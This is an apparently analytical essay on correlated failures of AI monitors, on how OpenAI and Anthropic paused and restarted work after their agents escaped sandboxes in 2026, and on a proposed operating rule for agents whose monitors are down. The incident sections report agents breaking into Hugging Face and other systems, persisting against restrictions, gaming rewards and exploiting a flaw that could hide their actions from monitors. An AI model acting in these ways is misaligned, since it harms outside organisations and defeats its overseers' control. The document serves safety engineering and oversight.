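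The number that matters for an exemption is the chance that one model is wrong when the other is wrong. If both models have the same error rate e, that chance is e + (1 − e)k, which is 55% in this example. For a yes-or-no verdict, k is therefore closely related to the beta factor.

Goel and colleagues extended the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each answer. With nine judges and 39 models, they found that judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The effect remained after they controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

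They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. This trend is worrying because people are most likely to rely on an AI checker when the work is too difficult for them to check. But the study can't establish the cause, and both studies mostly tested multiple-choice questions on models that are now at least a year old. Monitoring an agent through a long task is different, and the correlation between mistakes there could be higher or lower.

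### The same experiment with AI programmers

Two studies from 2026 measured whether different AI systems fail on the same inputs. They used newer models and a task closer to Knight and Leveson's, but neither tested monitors.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They made 69 attempts using different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

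Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about voting. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

The average of 131 failures per group combines two very different kinds of group. If 11,844 groups never failed, the other 5,452 must have failed about 416 times each, which is no better than a typical single program. The totals are consistent with roughly 18 of the 48 programs having the same mistake. A group with two or more of those programs would then fail whenever the mistake occurred, because the wrong answer would win the vote, while a group with one or none would almost never fail. An operator with three monitors would want to know which kind of group it had, and the average doesn't show that.

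The other study gives a less encouraging result over a wider range of problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that figure fell below 30%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

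The two studies are compatible. Combining different models helps, sometimes a lot, but how much depends on the models and the problems.

### Four causes that AI monitors can share

In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Valiaveedu (2026) describes AI as a "dependent failure mode", contrary to the usual assumption that failures are independent. Valiaveedu mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it. The paper is useful because it separates faults in one function, which engineers can repair locally, from weaknesses in the data or the model, which can affect every function and call for a deeper review. A pair of AI monitors can share at least four causes of failure, which need separate treatment because they have different remedies.

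Monitors can fail for the same reason if they learned from the same data. Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, studied programs that could use cameras to read gauges or watch for fires in nuclear plants. Developers often train such programs on public image collections, and it is not always clear how much these collections overlap. Two fire detectors from different suppliers may therefore have learned from the same pictures. If those pictures often showed a firefighter next to the flames, both detectors might treat firefighters as a sign of fire. Al Rashdan and colleagues concluded that the independence of such models was questionable. They added that overlap between training and test images can make a program look better in testing than it is.

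Another possible shared cause of failure is the model family. Two monitors may be versions of one underlying model, with the same tendencies and blind spots. The operator can usually find this out from the supplier, but not always. Kim and colleagues found two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

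Shared infrastructure is the cause of joint failure most like those in nuclear plants. Two unrelated models may run in the same data centre, receive their records through the same logging service and send their alarms over the same network. An outage in any of these stops both models, however differently they were trained. The beta factor suits these failures because a service is either up or down, and engineers can count how often an outage has stopped several monitors at once. The familiar remedies are to give the monitors separate infrastructure and to raise an alarm when records stop arriving, so that nobody assumes the system is safe because a monitor is silent.

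The last cause has no good parallel in a power plant. Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that text for signs of a dangerous plan. The monitor then gets its evidence from the model it is watching. If the text leaves out the real reason for an action, or contains something misleading, all the monitors that rely on it may fail together.

In a hypothetical example, 5% of dangerous actions leave no trace in the text, and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest.

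| Monitors in use | Dangerous actions missed by all |
|---|---|
| One that reads the text | 9.8% |
| Two that read the text | 5.2% |
| Ten that read the text | 5.0% |
| Two that read the text and one that checks the commands the model runs | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the monitor in the last row misses 20% of dangerous actions, four times the rate for a text monitor when the evidence is present. It still helps more than adding eight text monitors would, because it uses evidence other than the text.

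Valiaveedu makes the related suggestion of running a conventional rule-based system in parallel with the AI and letting that system take over when the risk rises. The rule-based system wouldn't share the AI's training data or model family, though it might still share its network.

### Where the beta factor stops fitting

The beta factor models failure as a breakdown, in which a component works until something disables it and then fails every time it is used. AI monitors do fail this way when a server stops, but most of the errors in these studies came from models that were running normally and mishandled an input.

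Suppose one action in ten is hard to judge. Each of two monitors misses 10% of the hard actions and none of the easy ones, and their errors on the hard actions are independent. Each monitor then misses 1% of all actions, and both miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so when one misses an action, there is a 10% chance that the other misses it too. An engineer who looked only at these totals would conclude that the monitors had a beta factor of about 0.1, much like the pair at the start of this section.

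If the watched system moves to more demanding work, where every case is hard, each monitor misses 10% of cases and both miss 1%, ten times as many as before. The monitors have not changed, and the beta factor measured in the old mode does not predict the increase. This is the main reason to be careful with that factor in a rule about mode changes. A move to a higher mode probably brings new kinds of input, so the old figure is least reliable when the operator wants to use it.

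Shared failures are more dangerous when an attacker chooses the inputs. Someone who finds a request that gets past both monitors can send it repeatedly, so the monitors' average error rate no longer predicts how often they will fail.

A single β also hides differences between monitors. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of those too. The Californian program failed on 936 tests in total, and the Virginia program failed on only about 35% of them. Someone who knew only that the Californian program was wrong could therefore have had some confidence in the Virginia one, but someone who knew that the Virginia program was wrong should have had none in the Californian one.

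A better approach is to estimate the error rates separately for each kind of input. Valiaveedu sketches a table for a program that reads temperatures, with a separate failure probability for each range. For two AI monitors, a similar table would record how often both miss the same dangerous action in each type of task. The operator could then check the figures for the mode it wants to enter. If there are none, it should not use figures from an easier mode. Choosing the categories will be difficult because a language model's inputs don't fall into neat ranges. Dangerous actions will also probably be so rare that developers will have to stage most of the examples.

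Shared weaknesses are easier to investigate in AI monitors than in pumps and sensors. When someone discovers that one monitor has missed something, engineers can usually give the other monitor the same input to see whether it misses it too. They can then vary the wording and the task to find out how far the weakness extends. NASA could not do this with the Shuttle's intermittent fault. But engineers can replay only the mistakes that someone has noticed, and if both monitors missed an action, there may be no alarm to prompt an investigation.

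## What did AI developers do in 2026 when their safeguards fell short?

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each stopped some of their work because their monitoring or containment was too weak. Each then had to decide when to restart and on what terms. Both companies were changing mode while their safeguards were in doubt, though neither described it in terms of operating rules.

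For an AI model, a higher mode usually means more access to the outside world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments). Employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and customers use it during external deployment. Moving a model to the next stage and restarting a training run are both upward changes.

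Stopping an AI model is much simpler than shutting down a reactor, and nearly all the difficulty is in restarting it. A stopped model takes no actions and produces nothing like a reactor's decay heat, so a developer can stop it even if every monitor has failed. Stopping doesn't undo what the model has already done, but waiting to restart it loses little except money and time.

### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

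In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI employees had access to an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. It had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) disclosed that the model had taken unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models gave up.

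Monitoring was available in this case, and OpenAI found the problem through it, but it was inadequate because many controls judge one action at a time. Over hours or days, a series of individually acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI stopped using the model internally. It evidently kept training and testing the model, since it taught the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session.

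OpenAI did not publish in advance any condition for resuming. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

This evidence is fairly thin because OpenAI gave no numbers, had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, and acknowledged that the model might not misbehave in the same way on a replay. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it did anything. "Low severity" may be too low a rating if the command is judged by what it could have led to, as Oak Ridge judges nuclear events.

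The user also decides what happens after the monitor pauses a session, and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is a weak check because the user is the person who most wants the work finished. Still, restoring only limited access was a sensible compromise, and OpenAI reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not say when the pause in access began or how long it lasted.

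### The restart before the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to exploit software flaws inside a sandbox. They escaped the sandbox and reached the internet.

OpenAI's well-known pause came after the breach, but it had also stopped and restarted the evaluations about two weeks earlier. That restart is the closest match to a reactor starting up with a monitor unavailable. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the 17 July message appears in Fortune (2026).

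| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down a service that supplies software to the sandboxes. OpenAI opens a security incident. |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations. Agents regain internet access. |
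| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity starts an investigation at OpenAI. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in. |

The people who handled the July outage repaired the service without understanding why it had failed. They did not know how much the agents had been communicating, because the May observation had not reached them in a form that showed its importance. NASA made a similar mistake with the Shuttle's fuel sensors.

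The evaluations also restarted without the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI was already using these monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents. But it had never applied them to these evaluations, so no monitor had failed and nobody had a reason to declare one out of service.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do without them. A filter that blocks dangerous actions would lower the models' scores, so there was good reason to remove it. The case is much weaker for going without monitoring, because a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't affect the scores until somebody intervenes.

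OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a further replay in which the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. These results probably make the monitors look better than they are, because by then OpenAI knew what to look for and had improved them to catch it. But an alert that took ten times as long would still have left a day to stop the agents.

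### What OpenAI stopped after the breach

OpenAI first stopped its frontier (most advanced) models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each piece of work separately before it resumed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI added that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

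OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026). It was using the smaller runs to study how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. This is reasonable if the smaller runs are less dangerous, because a complete stop would have left the company with no new evidence to base a restart on.

OpenAI said that before it restarted the largest run, it would assess the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. It did not publish how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August and restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains only that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting.

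The same post reports encouraging results for Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. In tests modelled on the July evaluations, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and training changes how a model behaves. OpenAI had found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the July breach. A good test result at the start of a run is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave by the end, so the developer needs monitors that work throughout.

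OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, and it extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

The new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This closely resembles a required action with a completion time, and it sensibly makes stopping the default. A dangerous agent could still run for about an hour, which would have been short enough in July but may be too long for a faster agent. The staff's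 deadline also starts with an alert, and the August posts give no deadline for acting when a monitor stops reporting.

Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", as tbreak reports, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but said the details and follow-through would matter. Judging by the restart, both had a point, because OpenAI did hold back a valuable training run for weeks, but outsiders cannot check what it learned in that time.

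### How Anthropic restarted its evaluations

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, explains that an outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model had been deliberately given internet access.

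Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its monitoring was again available but inadequate. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it had only used software to review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a congressional letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

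Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If three transcripts among many thousands contain an incident and reviewers check one in ten at random, they have a 27% chance of selecting at least one of the three. Anthropic did not publish what share of the transcripts it reviewed. Even reviewing every transcript afterwards would have been too late to stop the model.

The company set different terms for each kind of work.

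| Work | What Anthropic paused | Terms for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cyber evaluations | All those on unreleased models, briefly | A monitor that can block an action before it runs, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Cyber evaluations by outside partners | All those on unreleased models | Partners check the sandbox before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works |
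| Higher-risk training environments | All, for several weeks | A similar monitor; by 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some environments awaited a manual review or an updated monitor |

These are the most specific conditions either company published, because each ties a named safeguard to a particular activity. Anthropic did not list which activities continued, but the post mentions no pause in lower-risk training or in its service to customers that summer.

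If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, training may teach it to avoid being caught. Anthropic modified its training monitor to avoid creating this incentive, but did not explain how or report how well the modified version works.

Monitoring also fails when people ignore its warnings. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. As written, OpenAI's 30-minute rule guards against the same habit by requiring a pause when there is doubt.

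Developers can recover from a problem in training by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, an option that reactor operators lack. In February, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that had not yet learned the behaviour. A saved copy is a good end state, provided that the developer knows when the problem began. If the monitoring records for those days had been missing, Anthropic might have had to guess which copy to use or go back much further.

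Pausing evaluations deprives a developer of one way, though an imperfect one, to learn what a model is likely to do. In a follow-up in September, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a broken exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

### The September pause

In OpenAI's next incident, the monitoring worked. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

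OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models because containment had failed. The published reports do not list which activities continued. The pause shows that a good monitor is not enough to justify staying in an operating mode, because someone must still act on a warning in time, and an agent with internet access can take many actions in 18 minutes.

Accounts differ on what led OpenAI to pause training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, the agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained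 non-public information.

But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the configuration incident to 2 September. If that is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing training, though the date may be a misprint for 20 September.

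In the Associated Press report, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition is too vague for anyone outside the company to test. OpenAI published the actual terms on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier training now takes place offline. Before restarting, OpenAI also had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

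These tests involved running capable agents, so they were an exception to the pause on such agents. Nuclear rules make a similar exception for testing a repaired channel. A strong model is a good tester because it has much the same abilities as the model that the sandbox must contain. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

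The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

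### Has a monitor failed while agents were running?

As of November 2026, no developer appears to have publicly documented a monitoring service breaking down while agents were working. In the four decisions, the monitors were too narrow or covered too little of the work, except in September, when they worked as intended. Outages may be rare. Developers may also not report them, since people outside the company have no reason to ask about a short outage that causes no visible harm.

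The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found is more worrying than an ordinary outage because an agent that can hide its actions might do so exactly when it is about to misbehave. The reports do not say whether any agent did this.

The closest documented case involves chatbots. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors, about 400,000 a day, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Like the missing monitors at OpenAI, this was a gap in coverage, and the filters elsewhere would have appeared to work normally.

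OpenAI has also been reviewing its agents' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. The Reuters report does not say how much of this activity the monitors caught at the time.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case like those in other safety-critical industries. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

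The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the documentation should cover:

- Alignment training. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its plans.
- Containment. Developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach, after analysing whether it is safe to do so.
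- Monitoring. A live system should watch for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm. Transcripts should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The proposal has three strengths. It applies to continuing a run as well as starting one, which matters because a model can change for the worse partway through. Automatic pausing would remove most of the hour that the August procedure allows. Permanent transcripts would help a developer decide how far back to go when discarding bad training.

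However, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, even though the first of the four pauses concerned internal use. They also might not have covered the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's November post partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves to each new stage and extending monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

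A more basic objection is that OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough. British nuclear licensees answer to a regulator for their safety cases, but OpenAI can change its guidelines at any time. According to the November post, its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group, under the oversight of a committee of its foundation's board.

Voluntary commitments of this kind have not always lasted. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now argues for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. A joint slowdown would reduce the pressure on each company to restart early, but companies would still need a standard for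 deciding when a restart is safe.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI met its own proposed standard when it resumed training three days later. News reports of the restart mention tests, repairs and better monitoring, but no safety case. By November the company said it had introduced safety cases.

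## What could an operating rule for AI systems with monitors down say?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked out the terms of each restart after work had stopped. Operators of older machines write such terms in advance, and their rules have most parts in common.

| | American nuclear plants | Airliners | British trains | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What nobody may waive | A list for each reactor design, including diesel generators | Airworthiness equipment missing from the minimum equipment list | The Automatic Warning System, when a train enters service | No standard list; each plant's hazard analysis decides |
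| Limit on the exception | A completion time, often some days | 3, 10 or 120 days for most items | A place, usually the destination | A time limit for each bypass |
| Compensatory measures | Manual readings, water balances | Checks before departure, limits on the flight | Whatever the operator's contingency plan calls for | Enough to reduce the risk to the level the hazard analysis accepts |
| Who authorises it | Plant managers, or a senior operator in an emergency | The captain, within an approved list | The controller | Whoever holds the key or password |
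| Easier terms for moving down | The shutdown exemption | A crew in flight may always land | A train that loses the system on the way may finish its journey | The safety system shuts the process down by itself |

A regulator approves the nuclear and aviation lists, and the crew cannot add to them. The rail and process-industry rules leave more decisions to the operator, which is how the Southall train came to carry passengers with no substitute for its warning system.

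An AI agent waiting for its next task is like an aircraft at the gate, because holding it there only loses time and money. An agent partway through a change to a live system is more like an aircraft in flight, because stopping immediately may be unsafe. A rule for AI agents therefore needs to strictly bar them from starting tasks while monitors are down, with a separate, narrow permission to finish changes already under way.

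### Modes for an AI agent service

Suppose a company runs AI agents that write and test software and change the company's databases. The example rule below is for these agents, and its limits are invented.

An operating rule would first define the system's modes. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, argues that operators should define the boundaries of operation and then derive the requirements for AI within each boundary from the risk. Bye had an AI assistant draft the paper from its abstract, but discarded the draft because it concluded the opposite, that AI redefines the boundaries.

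| Mode | Name | What the agent can do | What must be operable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stopped | Nothing, because no model is running | Nothing |
| 1 | No tools | Answer in text, which a person may act on | Transcript log |
| 2 | Sandboxed tools | Run code in an isolated environment with no network | Transcript log, action monitor, network alarm, stop control |
| 3 | Live tools | Change working systems with its own credentials | Everything in Mode 2, a tested rollback and an engineer on call |

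The action monitor is a program that reads each command before it runs and can block it. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state.

Mode 3 puts the agent inside what Bye calls the control loop, meaning the functions that directly affect a plant's state in real time. Bye's main conclusion is that nuclear operators cannot use AI there, or on safety systems, without human oversight and control. A small program that controls the level in a tank is easier to accept because it has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and because a conventional safety system can take over if it fails. Mode 2 confines a general-purpose agent in some of the same ways.

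A move to a lower mode can be hard to verify. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The analysis is based on public documents, so it identifies possible failures rather than observed ones. In one, the company withdraws an agent's permissions but the agent still holds a credential issued earlier. In another, an engineer stops the agent but a process it started keeps running. A move from Mode 3 to Mode 1 should therefore count as complete only when someone has confirmed, from outside the agent, that its old credentials no longer work and that nothing it started is still running.

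### When a monitor counts as operable

The robotics survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways a monitor can fail. It may cover too little, use stale information, have the wrong threshold, become unavailable or send people too many alerts. The survey concludes that designers must specify what happens when a monitor fails, and that the most urgent protection must keep working on the robot itself when remote services fail.

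Only one of those failures, the loss of service, is obvious from outside. A useful definition has to cover the others as well. In the illustrative rule, the action monitor is operable if

- it receives every command from every agent in the mode, and confirms this with a signal each minute;
- it can block a command before it runs, and its alerts reach the engineer on call within a minute;
- it has caught a set of planted dangerous commands within the past hour;
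- its developers have tested it against the model that the agents now use;
- its network, logging service and power supply are working.

The fourth condition comes from a problem that Carlucci and colleagues describe. When a company upgrades an agent to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor is still set up for the old model. Under this definition, the upgrade makes the monitor inoperable until someone retests it.

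The second condition would have excluded some real monitoring. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, Anthropic and OpenAI described reviewing agents' sessions after they had ended, so a warning could arrive after an engineer had accepted the agent's code. That may be tolerable in a sandbox, where the code can do little harm before someone reads the warning, but not on a live database.

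The definition also reverses the NRC's presumption that equipment stays operable until evidence shows otherwise. A program can easily test another program every hour, so a monitor that misses a signal or a test can count as inoperable immediately. A fault that the planted commands don't test for could still go undetected indefinitely.

### The text of the rule

1. No agent may enter a higher mode unless everything that mode requires is operable. Nobody may waive this.
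2. When a required monitor becomes inoperable, the service accepts no new tasks in that mode and pauses every agent between commands. The safety officer on duty has 15 minutes to stop each agent, lower its mode or apply clause 4. If the officer makes no decision, the service stops the agents.
3. Any employee may pause an agent. The safety officer or the engineer on call may stop it or lower its mode, whatever is out of service.
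4. The officer may let an agent continue in its present mode only to reach a checkpoint that the company named before the task began. An engineer must approve each command, and the work may take no more than 60 minutes. The officer must also have evidence that the agent did not cause the failure.
5. The transcript log, the stop control and the rollback must work throughout. If one of them fails, clause 4 does not apply, and the officer stops the agent, if necessary by cutting off its machines, network or credentials.
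6. An agent may return to the higher mode once technicians have found and repaired the cause, the monitor has passed its tests, someone other than the agent's user has reviewed what the agent did in the meantime, and the officer has approved the return. Time used under clause 4 carries over if the same fault recurs.

The first clause has no equivalent of the NRC's route (b), which allows start-up after a risk assessment. That route relies on a risk already accepted at full power, and nobody has agreed on an acceptable risk for an unmonitored agent.

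Published proposals are more flexible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends checking that monitoring, protection and fallback are available before a robot begins a task, but lets the operator restrict the task instead of refusing it if any of them is missing. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that if an agent acts faster than its overseers can follow, the company should slow it down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. These are good measures for an agent already at work, but they are less suitable for starting one, because a company that can begin live work with a slower agent overseen by a tired engineer has less reason to repair the monitor.

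Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name someone who may expand an AI model's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. Clause 3 fills this gap. It lets all employees pause an agent between commands, and reserves the full stop, which can do more harm, for two people who can judge its effects. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, gives the example of an escalator, where anyone can press the stop button and a needless stop can injure riders.

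The permission in clause 4 exists because an abrupt stop can be the more dangerous choice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, says that entering a restricted mode must not create a new hazard. A robot arm carrying a heavy load, for example, may first have to put it down. Abrupt stops can also cause problems in software. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop that interrupts an agent after it has deleted something but before it has written the replacement, and another that leaves other programs locked out of data the agent was using.

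Clause 5 follows three of their proposed constraints. A company should never set up an agent so that it cannot safely stop the agent or undo its work. If the company finds that it has done so, it should restore those abilities before the agent takes any further action that affects safety. If harm has already followed, the company should shut the agent down by other means. Some evidence supports protecting the ability to stop an agent. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept, nothing stopped the system, and where an autonomous agent was involved, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop it.

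*Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), another survey, distinguishes three meanings of "recovery" that matter for the return to normal operation: removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for the task, and continuing the task. Repairing a monitor only restores the conditions. The Shanghai monograph calls for evidence that the cause of the restriction is resolved, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that someone must renew the machine's authority to act. Clause 6 requires both, along with a review of what the agent did while monitoring was down, because some of those actions could take effect later.

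A company can restore service in stages. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a filter against the way of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, then restored access in stages. A service with many agents could return a few of them to Mode 3 first.

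### A database migration interrupted halfway

An agent in Mode 3 is moving an online shop's orders from an old database table to a new one. It copies a batch, deletes it from the old table and begins the next. While it works on a batch, it holds a lock that prevents the shop from taking orders. The job takes 12 hours and is half finished. The current batch needs another 20 minutes. Every order will then be in exactly one table, and the agent will release the lock. Before the work began, the company chose the end of each batch as a checkpoint.

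At 14:00 the monitoring service fails. The officer can stop the agent at once, let it finish the batch while an engineer approves each command, or let it carry on with the whole migration.

To compare these, take the cost of restoring the database from a backup as one unit of harm, and assume the following:

- An abrupt stop has a 5% chance of making a restoration necessary. Databases can often undo an interrupted step by themselves, but a long migration consists of many separate steps.
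- A stop at a checkpoint has a 0.1% chance of doing so.
- The agent issues one seriously harmful command in every 500 hours of live work, and each costs 20 units.
- The engineer catches three in four harmful commands.

Unwatched, the agent then causes an expected 20/500 = 0.04 units of harm an hour. With the engineer watching, the figure is 0.01.

| Choice | Further work by the agent | Harm from stopping | Harm from the agent | Total |
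|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | None | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Finish the batch with an engineer watching | 20 minutes | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Carry on unwatched to the end | 6 hours | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Finishing the batch is about 12 times better than stopping immediately, while carrying on to the end is about five times worse. If the engineer watched for the full six hours, the total would be 0.06, which is still slightly worse than stopping immediately. Few people could read commands carefully for that long.

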